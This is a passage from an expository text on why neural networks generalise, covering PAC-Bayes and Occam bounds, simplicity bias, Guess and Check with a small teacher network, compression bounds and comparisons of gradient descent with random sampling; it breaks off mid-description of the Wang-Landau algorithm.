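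For nearly any smooth curve of hypothesis counts, Haussler and colleagues construct a class in which the error of the worst consistent hypothesis follows essentially the predicted pattern, so these sudden drops aren't just a product of loose bounds. For the binary perceptron with 10,000 weights, the counting bound guarantees perfect generalisation after about 1.1 million examples, while the group-by-group bound guarantees it after about 14,500.

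The theorem requires knowing the distribution of inputs and how many hypotheses have each error. It also applies only to finite classes, and its guarantee still covers the worst consistent hypothesis. In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, Martin and Mahoney (2017) nevertheless proposed returning to the statistical mechanics of learning to explain deep networks, instead of using worst-case limits on what a class can fit. For such networks, researchers have to estimate the distribution of errors.

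### Information gain

The rate at which the version space shrinks is enough to bound the average error, even if ρ is unknown. A new label that reduces the volume from V to V′ gives the learner log₂(V/V′) bits of information, which is one bit if the volume halves and zero if all the consistent hypotheses agree on the label.

Suppose again that the target is drawn from the prior and that hypotheses making up a share p of the volume label the next instance "yes". The expected information from the label is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), at most one bit. The Gibbs learner's chance of a mistake, 2p(1 − p), is at most half of this expected information. Haussler and colleagues build their average-case theory on this inequality, which implies that, on average, a learner that makes many mistakes must also gain a lot of information from the labels.

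Information adds up over examples, so if the volume after m examples is V, the learner has gained log₂(1/V) bits in total. For a Gibbs learner that predicts each label before seeing it and draws a new hypothesis after each example, the expected number of mistakes is therefore at most half the expected number of bits gained. On the forty-switch panel with equal weights, the volume can't fall below 2^(−40), so the learner gains at most 40 bits and makes at most 20 mistakes on average, however many examples it sees.

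### The PAC-Bayes bound

The information argument assumes that the target is a draw from the prior. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1998, drop this assumption and give a guarantee for the training set that the learner actually has. For a version space, the proof is short:

1. Give each hypothesis that fits all m examples a score of 1/(1 − e)^m, where e is its error, and give every other hypothesis a score of 0.
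2. A hypothesis with error e fits with probability (1 − e)^m, so its expected score is 1. (If e is 1, its score is always 0.)
3. The prior-weighted average of all the scores therefore has an expected value of at most 1. Since scores are never negative, this average exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
4. Only the version space contributes to the average. If its volume is V, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average score within it is at most 1/(Vδ).
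5. The score curves upwards as e increases, so the score at the mean error is no more than the mean score. If ē is the average error of the version space, then 1/(1 − ē)^m ≤ 1/(Vδ).

Taking logarithms gives

ē ≤ (ln(1/V) + ln(1/δ))/m

This is the Occam bound with the prior probability of one hypothesis replaced by the volume of the whole version space. If a thousandth of the prior volume is still consistent with the data after 100 examples, the average error is at most 9.9% for δ = 0.05. Unlike the Occam bound, this one works for continuous weights.

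A larger version space gives a better guarantee because a large volume of bad hypotheses is unlikely to fit many random examples. If a large volume does fit, most of it is probably good. The bound limits only the average error, so a small part of the volume can still be terrible, like the classifier that Theisen and colleagues constructed. At most a tenth of the volume can have an error more than ten times ē.

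The bound can be far above the true mean error. With a uniform density of errors and 98 examples, the volume is typically about 1/99, so the bound is 7.7%, while the mean error is about 1%. With one perfect hypothesis and a million guessers, the volume stops shrinking at about one in a million once the guessers are gone. After 30 examples the bound is still 56%, although the learner is almost certainly perfect. The volume would be the same if the one remaining hypothesis were a lucky guesser.

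For a neural network, V is the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data. If one network in a million fits 200 labelled examples, the average error of the networks that fit is at most 8.4%. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to label 200 inputs, and every network produces exactly one of them, so the values of V for all the labellings add up to 1. If coin tosses decide the labels, the expected value of V is therefore 2^(−200), and at that value the bound is 71%, worse than guessing. So even if a network can fit any labels, the bound can still be useful for labels that a large enough share of random networks produce.

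## Why would a random neural network that fits its training data generalise?

Some networks can fit any labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image networks on the relabelled images without changing the training settings. An Inception network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten categories. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on test images.

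The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. To build one, we give every hidden neuron the same weighted sum z of the input, with weights chosen so that each of the n inputs has a different z. Neuron j has a threshold just below the j-th smallest value of z. It outputs z minus this threshold if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. Only neuron 1 responds to the input with the smallest z, so we can set its output weight to give that input the right label. Only neurons 1 and 2 respond to the next input, so we then set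 neuron 2's output weight to give that input the right label. We set the remaining output weights in the same way, in order of increasing z.

A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A network with 2 × 60,000 + 3,072 = 123,072 weights can therefore be right on every training image and wrong on every test image. This network belongs to the version space of the training set, so a guarantee that covers every consistent network must be very weak here.

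*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains how random labels show that training can effectively reach more than a small, simple part of the hypothesis class. If the reachable part were simple, training and test error would be close together for any labels. With random labels, however, test error has to be high, while training error is almost zero. The standard techniques for improving generalisation don't explain the good results on true labels either. Adding random cropping of the training images and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

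### Simple functions take up more volume

The usual approach is to consider what a network computes for most settings of its weights, rather than everything it can compute. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs, in work on random networks discussed below. Suppose a hypothesis is a string of 1,000 bits, which the computer reads as a program until it reaches an end marker, ignoring the rest. A 20-bit program, including its marker, leaves 980 bits free, so one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) runs it. Only one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ runs a program that needs all 1,000 bits. If every string is equally likely, the short program is 2⁹⁸⁰ times as likely as the long one. This advantage comes entirely from the ignored bits. If we instead listed each valid program once and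 picked one uniformly at random, short programs would have no advantage.

A network's weights can be redundant in a similar way. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output, so a function that needs few neurons leaves many weights free.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the effect in a network small enough for the same function to turn up repeatedly. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes/no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible settings, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion random networks and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function would therefore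 fill about 1% of the volume, whereas an equal division would give each function a fraction of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

The researchers estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure anything much rarer than one in ten billion. But the high-probability functions were all simple. The researchers measured simplicity by writing each function as a string of 128 bits and checking how much a standard compression method could shorten it.

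They had expected this from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs, which limits the probability of an output with description length K to about 2^(−aK + b), where a and b depend on the map. The result implies that any bias must favour simple outputs, but it doesn't prove that a given map is biased. Thomas Fink has since announced a proof that a bias does arise in one idealised case, an exactly solvable layered model. According to the London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), adding layers to this model drives its outputs towards a distribution that falls exponentially with complexity.

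To connect this with accuracy, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated the volume of the version space for real images and used it in a PAC-Bayes bound. They split the ten classes of each data set into two groups of five, so that the labels were yes or no, and used 10,000 training images. The table gives their results for a convolutional network (a standard design for images). The last column gives the volume calculated from each bound.

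| Data | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound | Volume of the version space, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 10⁻⁶²⁰ |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 10⁻⁸³⁰ |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 32.0% | 48.5% | 10⁻²⁹⁰⁰ |

With coin-toss labels, the expected volume would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. So random networks produce the true MNIST labels vastly more often than a typical random labelling, though both are extremely rare. The estimated volume for the CIFAR10 labels is much closer to the coin-toss value, and the error bound is barely better than random guessing. As the researchers randomised more of the labels, the estimated volume shrank and the bound rose along with the true error.

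These bounds are estimates, not proofs, for the networks in question. The volumes are calculated using an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and a second approximation to handle yes/no outputs. The errors were measured on trained networks, while the bound applies to networks drawn at random from the version space.

### What happens when the bias is weaker

A correlation between simplicity and volume doesn't show that simplicity causes the good results. A test of that would change the bias but keep the set of possible functions the same. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; a version was published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) does this with networks whose neurons squash their input to a value between −1 and 1. When the random weights of such a network have a large spread, small differences in the input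 grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become more common.

The networks again had seven yes/no inputs, this time with ten layers of 40 neurons. The researchers trained them on 64 of the 128 input settings until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. Some networks had starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, and others had a standard deviation of 8. The networks with the larger standard deviation did much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did badly on very complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the data did no better than chance, as Mitchell's pairing argument implies.

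Mingard and colleagues estimate that the second kind of network still produces the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This bias isn't strong enough, because the number of functions with description length K grows like 2^K. To offset that growth, the probability of each function has to fall about as fast as 2^(−K). It does in the first kind of network, where the total volume at each level of complexity is nearly the same. In the second, it falls more slowly, so complex functions take up most of the volume.

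Mingard and colleagues also discarded every function above a complexity cap. As they raised the cap beyond the target's complexity, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly, just as the counting bound grows linearly with the logarithm of the class size. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, however large the class became, because the added functions had so little volume.

Changing the starting weights also changes training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the bias completely. But the researchers could predict, without using any facts about training, which functions the trained networks would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the volume by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the data. The predicted spread of complexities matched the trained networks well for several targets and training-set sizes. On MNIST and CIFAR10, where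 they couldn't do this calculation, a larger spread of starting weights again reduced accuracy. Extra layers also reduced accuracy in this type of network, so depth doesn't always strengthen the bias.

Pakman and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is a better starting point for an explanation than the volume hypothesis. Whether a network generalises well depends on the target, so the architecture alone can't determine whether good networks fill most of the volume, but it can determine a bias towards simple functions. This seems right, and it means that the explanation also depends on the world, because the targets we care about have to be simple in the sense that the network is biased towards.

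### Guess and Check with a small teacher

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a theorem along these lines for networks of finite size. They assume that a teacher network generates the labels. The learner uses Guess and Check: it draws random weights for a student network until the student fits every training example. Let p be the probability that a single random student is equivalent to the teacher, meaning that the two agree on a new input with probability 1. If p is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5, then with probability at least 1 − δ the student that Guess and Check returns has an error of at most ε, provided the number of examples is at least

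m = (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

The proof reduces the problem to Haussler's bound for a finite class:

1. Imagine drawing the random students before seeing the data and writing them in a list. Guess and Check returns the first student on the list that fits.
2. Each student is equivalent to the teacher with probability p, so the chance that none of the first τ (tau) students is equivalent is (1 − p)^τ, which is at most e^(−pτ). For τ = ln(2/δ)/p, this is δ/2.
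3. A student equivalent to the teacher fits any training set, so Guess and Check never goes past it. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the output is therefore one of the first τ students.
4. Those τ students are a finite class that doesn't depend on the training data. By Haussler's bound, (ln τ + ln(2/δ))/ε examples are enough to make every student among them that fits accurate to within ε, again except with probability δ/2.
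5. Since ln τ = ln(1/p) + ln ln(2/δ), the number of examples is about ln(1/p)/ε plus some small terms. The 3 ln(2/δ) in the lemma covers these terms and the rounding of τ to a whole number.

Guess and Check can return a student that isn't equivalent to the teacher. But the teacher still limits how many students the learner can try before stopping, and so how many chances there are for a bad student to fit the training data by luck.

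PAC-Bayes gives nearly the same result. Every student equivalent to the teacher fits the data, so the volume V of the version space is at least p, and the term ln(1/V) in the PAC-Bayes bound is at most ln(1/p). (Buzaglo and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round, but their conclusion needs the direction given here.) The PAC-Bayes bound is on the average error. The obvious way to turn it into a statement about most of the volume multiplies the number of examples by 1/δ, or 20 for δ = 0.05. The lemma avoids this factor. If we replace 3 ln(2/δ) with 6 ln(2/δ), then for all but a fraction δ of training sets, students with an error of ε or more fill less than a fraction δ of the version space.

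### How much a small teacher saves

To use the lemma, we need a lower bound on p. We consider networks with d₀ inputs, one hidden layer and a single yes/no output. The teacher has d₁* hidden neurons and the student has a larger number, d₁. Each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, one of which is zero. We also assume that neurons have no thresholds and output zero when their input is zero.

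A student is certainly equivalent to the teacher if its first d₁* neurons copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of all its other neurons are zero. Copying the incoming weights fixes d₀ × d₁* weights. The outgoing weights, copied or zero, are another d₁. The incoming weights of the unused neurons can be anything. So

p ≥ Q^−(d₀d₁* + d₁)

With 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons and 1,000 student neurons, a student has 101,000 weights, but only 1,500 of them have to take particular values. With Q = 256 (8 bits per weight), ln(1/p) is at most 1,500 × 5.545 = 8,318. For ε = δ = 0.05, the lemma then gives (8,318 + 11)/0.05, or about 167,000 examples. Counting all the possible students and applying Haussler's bound directly would give 11 million examples. The table covers different sizes of the two networks.

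| Student neurons | Teacher neurons | Examples by the lemma | Examples by counting all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 167,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 50 | 666,000 | 11 million |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1.2 million | 112 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 million | 11 million |

There is no advantage when the teacher is as large as the student. A wider student also needs more examples, because each extra neuron has an outgoing weight that must be zero. In the first row, these weights account for two thirds of ln(1/p). If we knew the teacher's size and considered only networks with five hidden neurons, we would need about 56,000 examples.

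In deeper networks, each neuron that copies the teacher also needs a zero weight for every unused neuron in the layer before it, so that the unused neurons don't affect its output. Suppose we add thresholds and a second hidden layer to the example, with 1,000 student neurons and 50 teacher neurons in each hidden layer. About 56,000 weights then have to take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues reduce this number by giving each neuron its own multiplier, as several common architectures do. Setting one multiplier to zero switches off that neuron for the whole next layer, so the count falls to about 11,600.

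Nobody could run Guess and Check on these examples. In the first row of the table, the guaranteed value of p is 2⁻¹²⁰⁰⁰, so the learner might have to draw 10³⁶¹² networks. The lemma describes what the version space contains, but a practical algorithm needs another way to find a network in it.

### When the error becomes exactly zero

Buzaglo and colleagues' main result requires weights with finitely many values. For continuous weights, they need the extra assumption that the training inputs lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons switch on. In simulations with random inputs, this distance was so small that the resulting guarantee was no better than the one for discrete weights.

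Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, handle continuous weights by counting dimensions, and reach a stronger conclusion: after finitely many examples, a random consistent network has no error at all. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- the task is regression, so each label is a real number, and the label is exactly the teacher's output, without noise;
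- some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly;
- the outputs of both networks are analytic functions, which means that near any point a convergent power series describes them;
- the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and the learner draws its network from a continuous distribution over the consistent settings of the weights.

Smooth neurons such as the squashing ones above satisfy the third condition. The common kind that outputs zero for any negative input doesn't, because its graph has a corner.

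Call the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher the *teacher-equivalent set*. The theorem then says that with probability 1, the number of examples needed for zero error is at most

dim(parameters) − dim(teacher-equivalent set) + 1

Each example adds an equation, since the student's output on that input must equal the label. A new equation normally lowers the dimension of a solution set by one, just as one equation in three unknowns defines a surface and two define a curve. So each example lowers the dimension of the set of wrong but consistent networks by at least one. The teacher-equivalent set keeps its dimension because its networks already satisfy every equation. Once the set of wrong networks has a lower dimension than the teacher-equivalent set, it has zero volume within the version space, just as a curve in a plane has zero area.

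A model with four parameters illustrates this. Let the student compute a(bx² + cx + d), and let the teacher always output 0. The student matches the teacher whenever a = 0, whatever b, c and d are, so the teacher-equivalent set has three dimensions and the theorem requires 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 examples. After one example, at x = 1, a wrong student is consistent if b + c + d = 0. That leaves three free parameters, as many as the correct students have, so a random consistent student may well be wrong. A second example, at x = 2, adds the equation 4b + 2c + d = 0, which leaves the wrong students only two free parameters. A random consistent student now matches the teacher with probability one, although some wrong students still fit both examples. One is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is wrong at every other x.

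For ordinary networks with the same number of layers as the teacher, Yoshida and colleagues' formula gives 1,507 examples in the earlier case of 100 inputs, 5 teacher neurons and 1,000 student neurons, now with thresholds. The student has 102,001 parameters. For networks whose neurons are purely linear, the number of examples is the teacher's parameter count plus one, however large the student is.

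Here 1,507 examples give zero error, whereas the lemma needed 167,000 for an error of 5%, because the labels here are exact real numbers. Such a label can carry unlimited information and gives an equation, while a yes/no label gives only an inequality, which removes part of the volume without reducing the dimension. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to classification, where continuous weights typically give an error that falls like 1/m.

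In practice, training stops when the error is small but not zero. Yoshida and colleagues show that if the learner draws from all weight settings within a small distance r of the version space, then after the same number of examples the error is at most proportional to r², except with a probability proportional to r. They don't say how large the constant in that probability is. The result also depends on distance between weights, and a network can have a small training error without its weights being close to those of any network that fits exactly.

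In simulations with linear networks of two, four and six layers, they used Guess and Check to draw 1,000 networks with a training loss below 0.01 for each training set size. Test losses were low by the time the training set reached the predicted size. They then tried LeNet, an early image network, on MNIST, but this evidence is weaker for two reasons. Nobody knows the teacher for handwritten digits, so they trained 30,000 networks on the whole data set, treated them as samples from the teacher-equivalent set, and used them to estimate that set's dimension. They also found their near-consistent networks mainly by ordinary training, though a method without gradients gave broadly similar results.

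### Is there a small teacher?

Both theorems derive good generalisation from a small teacher that is always right. Without one, the guarantees disappear, as they should. m coin-toss labels leave an expected volume of only 2^(−m), so any function that fits them typically has a p of about that size or less. The lemma then requires at least 0.69m/ε examples, which is more than m for any ε below 0.69. It therefore gives no guarantee for networks that memorise random labels, even with the same architecture and prior as for true labels. This is an advantage over the VC bound, which is the same in both cases.

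Real tasks may not have small teachers. A teacher with 100 inputs and five neurons in its first hidden layer can respond only to five weighted sums of those inputs. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real data sets vary in relatively few directions, and that the problem is milder for image networks, which start with only three colour channels and can have more in later layers.

Buzaglo and colleagues also work out how small the teacher would have to be for ImageNet. For ResNet18, a standard image network with about 12 million weights, the lemma would explain an error of 30% if some network with an eighth as many channels in each layer, and about 241,000 weights in total, labelled the images perfectly. For the larger ResNet50 and an error of 25%, the teacher could have only about 159,000 weights. Such a teacher seems unlikely to exist, since the full ResNet18 gets about 30% of test images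 wrong. They point out that a small teacher might exist even if ordinary training can't find it. That is possible, but no network has yet reached zero error even on the test set of MNIST, a much simpler benchmark, so the existence of a perfect teacher is unconfirmed there too.

If a perfect teacher exists, the volume V of the version space can never fall below p, so ln(1/V) must level off as the training set grows. Researchers could test for this, because ln(1/V) should keep rising if there is no such teacher. PAC-Bayes requires only that ln(1/V) be small compared with the number of examples, not that it level off, and Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that it was small enough for MNIST.

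### Compressing the trained network

Another approach is to produce a small network instead of assuming that one exists. We compress the trained network, count the bits, and apply a version of the Occam bound that allows some training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier that takes L bits to describe has an error of at most

training error + √((0.69L + ln(1/δ))/(2m))

This bound doesn't require a teacher or a perfect fit, but we must fix the code before seeing the data. Suppose a network has ten million weights and we train it on 1.2 million images. At 4 bits per weight, L is 40 million and the added term is about 3.4, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If we could describe the network in 100,000 bits, the term would be 0.17.

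Researchers have therefore looked for ever shorter codes. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful PAC-Bayes bound in 2017 for a small network with randomised weights on MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues then used standard compression methods to get one for an ImageNet network. According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), Lotfi and colleagues tightened such bounds in 2022. They trained the network within a small set of directions in weight space, which left only a few coordinates to record, and stored those coarsely. In 2024 they extended the method to language models, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls the results the first meaningful bounds for such models.

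A code that stores a network's weights gets longer as the number of weights grows, even if the network has learned very little. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the network. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained model and the same random seed. At each step, the model generates many candidate batches of text. A second model, which learns from real data, selects one batch using a rule that makes the selected text resemble its own output. The sender transmits only that batch's number, and both sides train their copies of the first model on the batch. If the two models already agree, the number takes hardly any bits. The receiver never needs the second model or the real data.

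Language models are commonly trained with 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight to get the most from a computing budget. For these models, the code takes about 1 bit per weight. The bound limits the average loss per token, which is −ln of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the bound is the training loss plus about 0.64, plus a term that depends on how much the loss varies. If the code took 4 bits per weight, the 0.64 would rise to 2.0. Guessing uniformly has a loss of 10.8.

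Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for models with billions of weights. These bounds are better than those from 4-bit storage, even on the unrealistic assumption that 4-bit storage loses no accuracy. They also improve as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls. At a fixed level of performance, the total code length even fell as the number of weights rose a hundredfold. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to the complexity of the function a network has learned, as we would expect from the simplicity-bias argument.

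The guarantee applies to the model that the receiver reconstructs, not to a model trained on the real data in the usual way, although the two perform similarly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* makes the same objection to compression bounds in general, which hold for the compressed network but may fail for the original. The code is also impractical for sending a model, since finding the right batches can take exponentially long, but one can calculate its length without finding them.

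A code of this kind is short because training from a known starting point can reach the network with little further information. The prior behind the bound therefore includes the training algorithm as well as the architecture. A short code doesn't show that the network's function fills a large volume of weight space, and random draws of the weights might almost never produce that function.

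## Does gradient descent find better networks than random sampling would?

A network may generalise because of its architecture or because of how it was trained. According to the volume hypothesis, good networks, meaning those that generalise, fill most of the version space, so any method that reaches a consistent network without favouring bad ones will probably reach a good one. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) starts from the rival view that most networks that fit the training data don't generalise well, but gradient descent tends to find the ones that do.

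We can compare the two views by training many networks on some data, drawing others at random and keeping those that fit the same data (Guess and Check), and testing both groups. Both views could be partly right, since random networks that fit the data could do much better than chance while trained ones do better still.

### What gradient descent prefers

Vardi describes a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on the usual loss. If some linear classifier fits the training data, the direction of the weights converges to that of one member of the version space, the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the classifier's score in favour of the correct label. This falls as z grows but never reaches zero, so training continues after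 the classifier gets every example right. By then, the examples with the smallest z contribute nearly all of the loss, so the updates depend mostly on them.

The earlier temperature example shows why this can help. The version space was the gap between the warmest negative example and the coldest positive one, and the maximum-margin threshold is the midpoint of that gap. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, the midpoint is off by a quarter of the gap on average, compared with a third for a threshold picked at random from the gap.

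The results for neural networks are weaker. They cover networks where multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Once the loss on such a network is small enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, but that point may not even be a local maximum. Vardi says researchers don't understand gradient descent's bias well for networks outside this class, including the widely used ResNets. Convergence can also be extremely slow. For a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/ln T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

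So gradient descent favours some consistent networks over others, but these theorems don't show how much accuracy it gains in practice.

### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a million networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. They stopped each run as soon as the network got every training image right. They recorded its answers on 100 test images and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. For comparison, they drew a million patterns from an approximation to the Gibbs learner.

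The trained networks had an average error of 1.88% and the sampled ones 1.61%. The two methods also produced largely the same labellings. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to label 100 images, 913 that appeared in both groups accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the sampled ones. The researchers found similar agreement with other optimisers, clothing images and film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason for good generalisation and that gradient descent makes only a second-order difference.

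The matching patterns are less surprising than they seem given that 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are possible. Both methods get about 98 of the 100 images right, and if the same few images are hard for both, they will often make the same mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found that they could predict the frequency of joint mistakes quite well by multiplying the error rates for individual images.

The sampling also differed from Guess and Check by using formulas that are exact only for infinitely wide networks. It also treated the labels as the numbers +1 and −1, so it favoured networks whose outputs on the training images were close to those numbers. A network that barely classifies a training image correctly belongs to the version space, but this method would rarely return it. In other experiments the researchers required only correct labels, which took a further approximation. The frequencies for trained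 and sampled networks were still strongly correlated, but didn't match as closely.

### Sixteen handwritten digits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested networks of finite width directly. They proposed what they called the volume hypothesis and reported that Guess and Check reached test accuracy comparable to gradient descent's. They used versions of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training examples. Guess and Check is impractical for much larger training sets, because a learner that guessed labels by tossing coins would need about four billion attempts to fit 32 examples, and twice as many for each additional one.

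Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the earlier experiments had given gradient descent poor starting weights. With each method, they produced 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. The networks from Guess and Check had an average test accuracy of 82.8%. Those from gradient descent averaged 83.6% when the starting weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, and 96.3% with better starting weights.

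The difference comes from the size of the starting weights. These networks have no thresholds, and each neuron outputs either zero or its weighted sum, so multiplying all the weights in a layer by five multiplies the output by five. Doing this in every layer of a five-layer network multiplies the output by 5⁵ = 3,125. The predicted label doesn't change, so the scale doesn't affect Guess and Check.

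The size of a network's outputs makes a large difference to gradient descent. Suppose the network with smaller weights has a score of z = 0.01 in favour of the correct label. The loss then falls at a rate of about 1/2 as z increases, which is steep enough for gradient descent to keep increasing z. In the network with larger weights, z is 31.25 and the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Training then effectively stops as soon as the labels are right, although some training images may still be very close to the boundary. The standard remedy, *Kaiming initialisation*, scales each layer's starting weights to keep the outputs at a moderate size.

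Peleg and Hein tested whether properly initialised gradient descent does better than Guess and Check only because it keeps lowering the loss after fitting the labels. They stopped some runs after one pass through the data, when the networks' losses, adjusted for scale, were similar to those from Guess and Check. At these similar losses, the networks trained by gradient descent were still more accurate.

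They also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved nearly all of these networks, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from ordinary starting weights. This is strong evidence that gradient descent moves towards an unusually good part of the version space, at least with so few examples. But the architecture also contributes a lot to accuracy, since a random network that fits 16 images gets 82.8% of test images right, while guessing the labels would get about half right.

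### Wider and deeper networks

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using three architectures and images from both MNIST and CIFAR10. Wider networks did better after gradient descent, but Guess and Check scored about the same at every width. A random network's chance of fitting the training data hardly changed either. So the benefit of width in these experiments came from gradient descent.

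Depth had the opposite effect. Extra layers made Guess and Check worse, and gradient descent either got worse too or stayed the same. Deep random networks were also less likely to fit the data. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, since it affects both methods, but they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

In 2025, Alexander and colleagues proved theorems about width and depth for *matrix factorisation*, a simplified model of a neural network. The learner must recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. Its hypothesis is a product of several matrices. The number of matrices corresponds to a network's depth, and their inner dimension to its width.

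The first theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow. It assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a distribution symmetric about zero, and that reversing the sign of the input to any activation function between the matrices reverses the sign of its output. The test measurements must also be orthogonal to the training measurements, meaning that the two have no overlap. As the width goes to infinity, Guess and Check predicts no better than a random product drawn without looking at the data. Each entry of a very wide product is a sum of many small random terms, so the entries behave like independent random numbers, and knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. Gradient descent can still recover the hidden table in these wide models, so this is the first proved case in which it outperforms Guess and Check.

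The second theorem lets the depth grow instead. It assumes no activation functions, a hidden table of *rank one* (every row is a multiple of the same row), and measurements varied enough to tell such tables apart. In the limit, Guess and Check generalises perfectly. Multiplying many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others, so the product is almost always close to rank one. If a rank-one table has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second row, the missing entry must be 6, whereas in the very wide model it could be anything.

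Neither theorem matches Peleg and Hein's experiments, in which depth hurt Guess and Check but width didn't. The theorems' assumptions probably explain much of the difference. A rank-one target is simple in the way that deep products tend to be, but nobody knows whether deep random networks suit real images equally well. The test measurements in the width theorem are also unrelated to the training ones, while a test image of a 7 resembles the 7s in the training set. A very wide random image network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, which is how Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide networks could have an error of only 1.61%.

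### Measuring volume with methods from physics

Guess and Check is impractical beyond a few dozen examples, so other researchers have estimated volumes without sampling networks at random. Zhang (2022) did this in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* for a small network that learned to classify points on spirals. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

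In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to several more realistic tasks. They treated a network as a physical system in which the weights are the positions of particles and the training loss is the energy. They then used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to find the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, the volume often peaked at a test accuracy at least as good as that of well-tuned gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded at a width of 1,000.

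Pakman and colleagues tried to reconcile this with Peleg and Hein's results by suggesting that the volume hypothesis fails for small training sets and becomes more accurate as the data grow. They tested this on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings, too many to check one by one, as researchers had done for small networks in 1990. They instead used the *Wang-Landau algorithm*, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a material at each energy.

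The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. We can think of each pair (A, Q) as a bin. The algorithm begins with the same estimate for every bin and then walks through weight space:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights of the current network to get a proposed new one.
2. Find the bins of the current and proposed networks. If the current estimates for these bins are g and g′, move to the proposed network with probability g/g′, or with certainty if g/g′ is above 1.
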